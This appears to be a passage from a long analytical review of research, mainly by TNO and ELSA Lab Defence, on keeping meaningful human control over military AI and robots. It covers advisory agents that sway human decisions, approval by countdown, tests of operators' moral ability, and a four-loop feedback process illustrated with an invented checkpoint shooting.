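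The professionals seldom read the explanations because they felt too rushed, although they called them useful afterwards. One pointed out that reading a single explanation meant missing decisions about three other patients. Many changed their minds when the adviser disagreed with them, and they assumed its advice reflected what doctors generally decide. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. In fact, the advice came from ten people without medical expertise, who had judged the same patients with no limit on beds.

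People therefore felt most in control in an arrangement where they deferred to a source they had misunderstood. A student thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, reports a related result from a similar triage task, in which participants failed to correct for the bias of an adviser that gave no explanations. Having people make every decision satisfies the wording of the TNO definition but does not ensure that they judge independently.

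Van der Waa and colleagues present their study as exploratory, and its design supports only modest conclusions. Seven people did one task, and one missed the round with the shared list because of a technical fault. Everyone met the agents in the same order, so practice and fatigue may have affected the comparison. No group worked without explanations. The paper reports how people felt about their control rather than whether the teams made better decisions.

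It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to soldiers. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted the teams in 53 experimental papers into five types and questioned whether results carry over from one type to another. A team of three soldiers and five robots is very different from one professional working with one program.

### The lab's advice pattern

ELSA Lab Defence also studied the problem of advice. In a 2024 interview in the ELSA Labs magazine, Ivana Akrum and Marlijn Heijnen said they were investigating whether patterns for military teams could help to find ethical, legal and societal problems as well as solve them. They hoped to deliver validated patterns that designers could reuse in different settings.

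The diagram printed with the interview starts with team members performing the task and monitoring their surroundings. The next four steps are to give advice, explain it, monitor the response and make the decision. In the monitoring step, the system presumably checks how the person reacts to the advice before the decision, so it could detect someone accepting a recommendation within a second without opening the explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues had similarly recommended that agents track people's workload and reliance and adapt their explanations. Akrum and Heijnen gave no test results, and such monitoring could become another source of interruptions.

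### Firefighters and missed decisions

*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) examines an arrangement in which the machine flags moral decisions. Rotterdam's fire service already sends robots into buildings too dangerous for people, and firefighters mostly steer such robots remotely. The proposed robot would be more autonomous and would recognise morally sensitive situations from features such as the number of victims, the duration of the fire and the risk of collapse. It would explain each such situation to an operator, leave the decision to them and handle the rest itself. The operator could step in at any time.

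The dangerous cases are those in which the robot wrongly keeps a moral decision. The researchers call such a case a hit if the operator steps in and a miss if not. An unnecessary intervention is a false alarm. If the robot wrongly keeps ten moral decisions and the operator catches eight, the hit rate is 80 per cent. If the operator also intervenes 32 times without need, only 8 of the 40 interventions were necessary, a "true discovery rate" of 20 per cent.

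Verhagen and colleagues held a 90-minute online discussion with five researchers who had published on meaningful human control, but did not test the robot itself. They gave the researchers six deliberately provocative statements. One was that a robot is still under meaningful human control if the operator knows that a decision is morally sensitive but is too overloaded to intervene. All five researchers disagreed. One described the problem as an operator having less capacity than responsibility, which is a good description of a moral crumple zone.

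If the operator was unaware of the problem, the participants wanted to know why. An operator who had no means of noticing it should not take the blame, and the designer may then be responsible. The participants also warned against judging control by results alone, since a person in full control can still make a bad decision.

Two participants thought that the hit rate matters for meaningful human control and false alarms do not. That seems right for a single decision but doubtful over a whole mission. Operators who intervene unnecessarily 32 times have less attention left for the next real problem, and the soldiers in the robot dog study had already complained about having to approve too much. The discussion clarifies what a test should measure, but it involved no firefighters, robot or simulated fire, so it cannot show that the arrangement works.

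### Uncrewed boats and silent approval

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) applies the patterns in a military setting again, to control screens for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. The study had funding from a Dutch Ministry of Defence research programme. In one version of the screens, the system proposed tasks and a person chose among them. In the other, the person set goals, the system chose and carried out the tasks, and the person could intervene only afterwards.

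Two naval experts tried both versions in a scenario that grew from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither was clearly better throughout. The TNO researchers then combined them into a mixed pattern, in which the system collects and interprets information largely on its own, the person chooses from ranked actions, and routine manoeuvres can go ahead automatically. Actions that are critical to safety or could escalate a conflict need human approval. Two further experts assessed this version, and the researchers concluded that the right amount of automation differs between the stages of a decision. They acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated the benefits they claim for the mixed pattern, and four experts are too few to establish those benefits.

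The detailed design also weakens the promise of approval, because the system may take a critical action either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown ends without a veto. An operator who is busy with another boat could "approve" an escalation by doing nothing. The TNO definition requires that the operator have enough time and information, and a countdown guarantees neither. A design team could fix this by making the countdown end in no action, at least for the use of force. In missile defence, though, doing nothing may also lead to deaths, so people would have to choose the default for each kind of action before the mission.

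## Testing human control and keeping it while a system is in use

A team design pattern sets out who should decide, but a design team still has to find out whether those people can. Van Diggelen and colleagues want teams to test this in the laboratory, in many rounds, because a failure in the field could kill someone. They propose three measures:

- **Experienced control.** How much control do people feel they have while they work with the machine? Testers can ask them in questionnaires and interviews.
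- **Moral ability.** Did the decision maker have the expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well and to grasp the moral side of the decision? For realtime control, testers check whether the operator's screens supply enough information. For prior control, they check how accurately the person predicted the moral circumstances of the mission.
- **Agreement with values.** Did the team behave as its human members think right? Nobody can look these values up, so testers ask the members afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

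### Feeling in control without having it

An operator on shore might supervise an armed patrol boat by video, with an abort button to stop it. She tries the button twice on a quiet afternoon, the boat stops both times, and she rates her control at six out of seven. But the video reaches her eight seconds late, and the boat fires five seconds after it classifies a contact as hostile. If it mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker, it will have fired before she sees anything. Her experienced control is high, but her moral ability is close to zero. Testers could expose this by sending a simulated fishing boat across the bow and comparing when it appears on her screen with the last moment the button works.

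The reverse also happened in the triage experiment, where the health professionals felt they had no control over an agent that followed rules they had chosen. A questionnaire therefore cannot replace a test of moral ability.

British defence researchers use the term "nominal human control" for cases like the patrol boat, where a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy or absorb the blame. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, draw on a NATO research group whose members included van Diggelen and Heijnen. Their paper divides control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

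- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change what the system does, at the time or in advance
- enough time to decide and act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- the ability to predict how the system will behave

The group drafted requirements for each. One requires the system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. Each project has to replace the words in brackets with a figure and a test. The patrol boat's designers might require 15 seconds between a contact's appearance on the screen and the last chance to abort, a requirement the boat would fail. Setting a figure makes moral ability much easier to test, although choosing 15 seconds rather than five requires evidence about how quickly people recognise a moral problem.

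Agreement with values is the weakest of the three measures, because the people who made the decisions also judge them and have an interest in approving. The robot dog study did not really test this measure, because its workshop collected the soldiers' values but did not ask them to judge their team's decisions.

### Cadets and their advisers

Asking people afterwards also assumes that their moral preferences are fairly stable. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) found that advice could change these preferences twice in one sitting. All six researchers work at American institutions, including the US Air Force Academy and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and none belongs to TNO or ELSA Lab Defence.

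They had 62 US military cadets, with an average age of 19, work with an adviser for three months during a course in military strategy. They randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot and 21 to a human adviser. Both kinds of adviser did the same work in a simulated command centre, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. Each cadet then faced an imaginary war with five options:

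| Option | Who is sacrificed | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most soldiers, some civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of both | 5 million |
| 4 | Most civilians, some soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

The cadets first chose without advice. They then read their adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which pointed to option 5, and chose again. Finally, the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, which pointed to option 1, and the cadets chose a third time.

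After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and the median moved from option 2 to option 3. The proportion who changed was almost the same with the robot (20 of 41) as with the human adviser (10 of 21). After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, and the median returned to option 2.

Sixteen of the 30 ended where they had started. Tossell and colleagues describe the change in the other 14 as lasting, but the effect of the first recommendation did not last. Only one cadet in the whole sample finished more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, so at least 13 of those 14 must have finished more protective of civilians than before they received any advice.

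The cadets rarely said that they were deferring to the adviser; such statements made up at most 8 per cent of the written explanations at either stage. Several cadets in the robot group rejected a machine as a moral guide ("I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote), yet that group shifted about as much as the other. A questionnaire asking cadets how much control they felt they had could easily have missed the adviser's influence.

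The study had no group that reconsidered its answer without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. The two recommendations always came in the same order, and the second matched the way most cadets already leaned. The human-advised group, with 21 cadets, was too small to establish that robots and people are equally persuasive. Every cadet had worked with an adviser for three months, so the study cannot show whether the long acquaintance mattered, and one cadet with a human adviser could not remember who the adviser was.

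Even so, the cadets' answers add to the doubts that the triage experiment raised about designs in which the machine advises and the person decides. A system that always recommends the option with the fewest total deaths could shift many decisions toward that option, even though a person makes each one.

Tossell and colleagues recommend that advisers present competing values side by side, show the trade-offs and prompt people to reflect. Designers could also ask for the person's own choice before the advice appears. In testing, they could give different people the same case with opposite recommendations and count how often decisions follow the advice. These steps add little time to a test, but in a real engagement that lasts a few seconds there may be no time for a second opinion.

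### What TNO has built

TNO has also worked on two tools of its own, according to its undated web page *Meaningful human control in defence applications*. One is a prototype system for delegating tasks to robots, which people already use, and the other is a laboratory test that measures the degree of human control. The page presents both as advances from work with the Dutch Ministry of Defence, NATO and universities, so the research is at least partly military, although TNO also sees uses in policing, logistics and care. The page gives no design or results for either tool, so it is unclear, for example, whether the laboratory test measures moral ability or only what people feel.

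A newer instrument is meant for AI in general. Engineers Online's *TNO ontwikkelt meetinstrument om verantwoord gedrag van AI te controleren* (November 2026) reported that TNO was developing it to show how far AI systems keep in practice to values set beforehand, such as privacy and safety. The article describes an aim, not a military demonstration. Earlier, TNO's *How do you measure something that keeps changing?* (2026) described work with organisations on measuring generative AI, using a municipal chatbot as its example.

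Such an instrument could strengthen the measure of agreement with values. Testers could compare behaviour with a standard written in advance, instead of relying on what the team thinks afterwards, and repeat the comparison after every software update. Any mistakes in the standard would still affect the results.

### From goal functions to a feedback loop

A test result applies to one version of a system, one crew and one setting, but software changes, crews rotate and enemies adapt. TNO researchers therefore proposed a process for keeping human control throughout a system's life. The process has changed considerably since its first version.

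In 2019 Elands, Huizing and colleagues proposed giving machines a *goal function*, a formula that scores possible outcomes by combining several goals with different weights. For example, a self-driving car might weigh travel time against comfort, road safety and pollution. In their military version, the legislature sets the ethical goals and the commander adds the goals of the mission. The machine looks for the course of action with the best score and explains it to the commander, who can approve or veto it. A "socio-technological feedback loop" should keep the ethical goals up to date as society and technology change.

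How a machine handles uncertainty can change which action it chooses. Suppose course A has a 90 per cent chance of harming nobody and a 10 per cent chance of harming 20 people, while course B will certainly harm three. A harms two people on average, so a machine that minimises expected harm chooses A, while one that guards against the worst case chooses B. Elands and colleagues mention both rules as technical options, but choosing between them is a moral decision, and by their own reasoning the legislature should make it.

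They also hold anyone who overrides the machine's plan accountable for disregarding the limits set from above, and that person may have to answer to the judicial authorities. This would give an operator who doubts the plan a good reason to keep quiet. It fits poorly with the later TNO view that people should make every moral decision.

The feedback loop became the main idea of *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023), a paper for REAIM, an international summit on military AI. The method starts with a team of lawyers, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and others who have a mandate to decide. The team assesses the risk of unintended harm, defines the values and goals, and chooses how to represent them; a few rules may be enough. It then tests the system and repeats the process periodically.

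In one example, small drones carrying grenades attack a UN compound while refugees walk towards it. The commander shoots down only drones that are not above the refugees, until she loses the video that shows where the refugees are. She can then keep firing without it, stop firing, or switch the defence to automatic. She chooses the automatic mode, which still receives data and avoids shooting drones above people, but is less accurate than a skilled operator.

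That may well be the best option. But Elands and colleagues add that a human must take over if the situation goes beyond what the machine's models cover. Here the human would take over without a picture of the refugees. The designers would have to prepare for that case too, for example by making the machine stop firing near any area it can no longer interpret.

### The four loops

Heijnen and colleagues gave the process its current form and name, the socio-technical feedback loop (SOTEF). It consists of four nested loops. The outer loops usually run more slowly and set limits for the inner ones, while experience in the inner loops can change the outer ones.

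| Loop | What it settles | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Laws, policies and principles for military AI | New applications from designers, and experience in operations |
| Design | Roles, responsibilities and requirements for people and machines | New rules, technical limits that developers discover, and incidents |
| Development | The working system, the training and organisation around it, and its tests | New requirements, failed tests and problems in use |
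| Operation | Whether to use the system, how to configure it for a mission, and how people act with it | Changes in the situation, and reviews before, during and after use |

In 2023, configuration was a separate loop. Heijnen and colleagues later made it part of operation. They point out that designers often neglect the time between finishing a system and using it. A commander can use that time to set limits, arrange exercises and adapt the system to a particular place, but methods to support this are lacking.

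They also classify methods of control by *response time*, the time between a person's act of control and the behaviour it affects:

- **Immediate:** under ten seconds, as when an operator takes over a drone.
- **Medium:** from ten seconds to a day, as when a person and a machine plan a mission together.
- **Long:** over a day, as when engineers select training data or legislators prohibit use in cities.

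The boundaries are flexible, because a delay that is harmless in one operation may be fatal in another. Of the 15 methods in the overview, 11 are classed as long, two as medium and two as immediate. Most of the methods therefore take effect long before contact with the enemy, which is consistent with the preference for prior control.

### An incident at the gate

Heijnen and colleagues illustrate the method with a military base in a city. For months, attackers have driven cars full of explosives at its gate, blending in with ordinary traffic until they accelerate at the last moment. The base commander has authorised remotely activated, rapid-fire guns. A guard orders them to fire at a vehicle identified as hostile, and they then fire automatically within a fixed zone. There is too little space to keep base personnel out of that zone entirely, so the guns may hit bystanders. The guard may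 also misidentify a car.

Before anyone uses the guns, legal experts review them, designers specify the guard's screen and what happens when something fails, and guards receive training. Heijnen and colleagues describe incident monitoring in general terms. An invented incident shows how this monitoring could work.

Suppose a man is rushing an injured relative to hospital and drives towards the gate at 60 kilometres an hour. His car contains no explosives, but the guard's screen marks it as a likely attacker. She has four seconds to decide, orders the guns to fire, and kills the driver.

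**Operation.** During those four seconds, the only control was the guard's choice to fire or hold fire. That evening the commander has to decide whether to leave the guns on, since a real attacker may come in the morning. He closes the road to civilian traffic for a week and sends the recordings and the guard's account to the developers, designers and legal reviewers.

During development, the engineers discover that their training images include many attack cars but few civilians driving fast. They add examples and repeat the tests. They could also make the software require stronger evidence before it marks a car as hostile, but it would then miss more attackers. The engineers return this decision to the designers because it requires a value judgment about how many missed attacks are acceptable to spare one innocent driver.

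During design, the designers work with soldiers and people who can speak for local residents to decide how to weigh the two errors. They also ask whether four seconds, in which the car covered about 67 metres, was ever enough. Concrete barriers that force traffic down to 20 kilometres an hour would give the guard about 12 seconds over the same distance, and a driver who crashes through them would be easier to recognise as an attacker. The designers test the new layout in a simulator with hurried civilians as well as attackers, and measure the guards' moral ability as well as their confidence.

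**Governance.** The legal reviewers learn that the system was originally approved on the assumption that guards could tell attackers from civilians in the time available. They now allow the guns only at gates where barriers slow the traffic. This rule constrains every inner loop. Designers have to include barriers, developers have to test the system with them, and a commander at another base may not switch on the guns until the barriers are in place.

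The example is a good argument for linking the loops. Retraining the guard without other changes would have left the next guard with the same four seconds, and improving only the software would have left an engineer to decide how to balance the two errors. Timing is also a problem, because a new rule may take months and the commander needs an answer that night. Heijnen and colleagues expect incidents to trigger changes in the outer loops, but they do not say how serious an incident must be or who can order the guns switched off in the meantime. Unless this is settled, each group can assume that another will deal with the incident.

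### Getting the right people to take part

The method needs many people to cooperate for years, and its developers acknowledge that this will be hard. They recognise that a project may co-opt its critics. For instance, a human rights organisation that helps to design the gate guns may find it harder to criticise them after the shooting. Heijnen and colleagues also concede that the openness and harmony the method relies on are rare in practice.

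They reply that the method will supply arguments and tools for getting people involved, and that they will collect and share experience of whom to involve and how. That may help with organisation but does little to prevent co-optation. A critic's independence depends on who pays, who may publish and who can leave, so a project would need to settle those terms at the start.

Choosing the participants raises a similar problem. Elands and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a formal body, probably the government, should decide who takes part, and noted that no institution yet existed to judge whether a team represented everyone relevant. If the government also wants to field the weapon, it has an interest in choosing participants who are likely to agree with it.

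Heijnen and colleagues say that people need resources early, but not who should provide them. Their general advice is to match the effort to the risk, with the most extensive moral analysis for the most dangerous systems. This is reasonable for a project with a fixed budget, but it requires someone to judge a system's risk before the analysis that would reveal it.

The gate incident could serve as one of the scenarios that Heijnen and colleagues recommend for drawing out unspoken values. Guards, residents and engineers who watched it might discover that they disagree about how long a guard should wait, a question few of them would have thought to raise in an interview.
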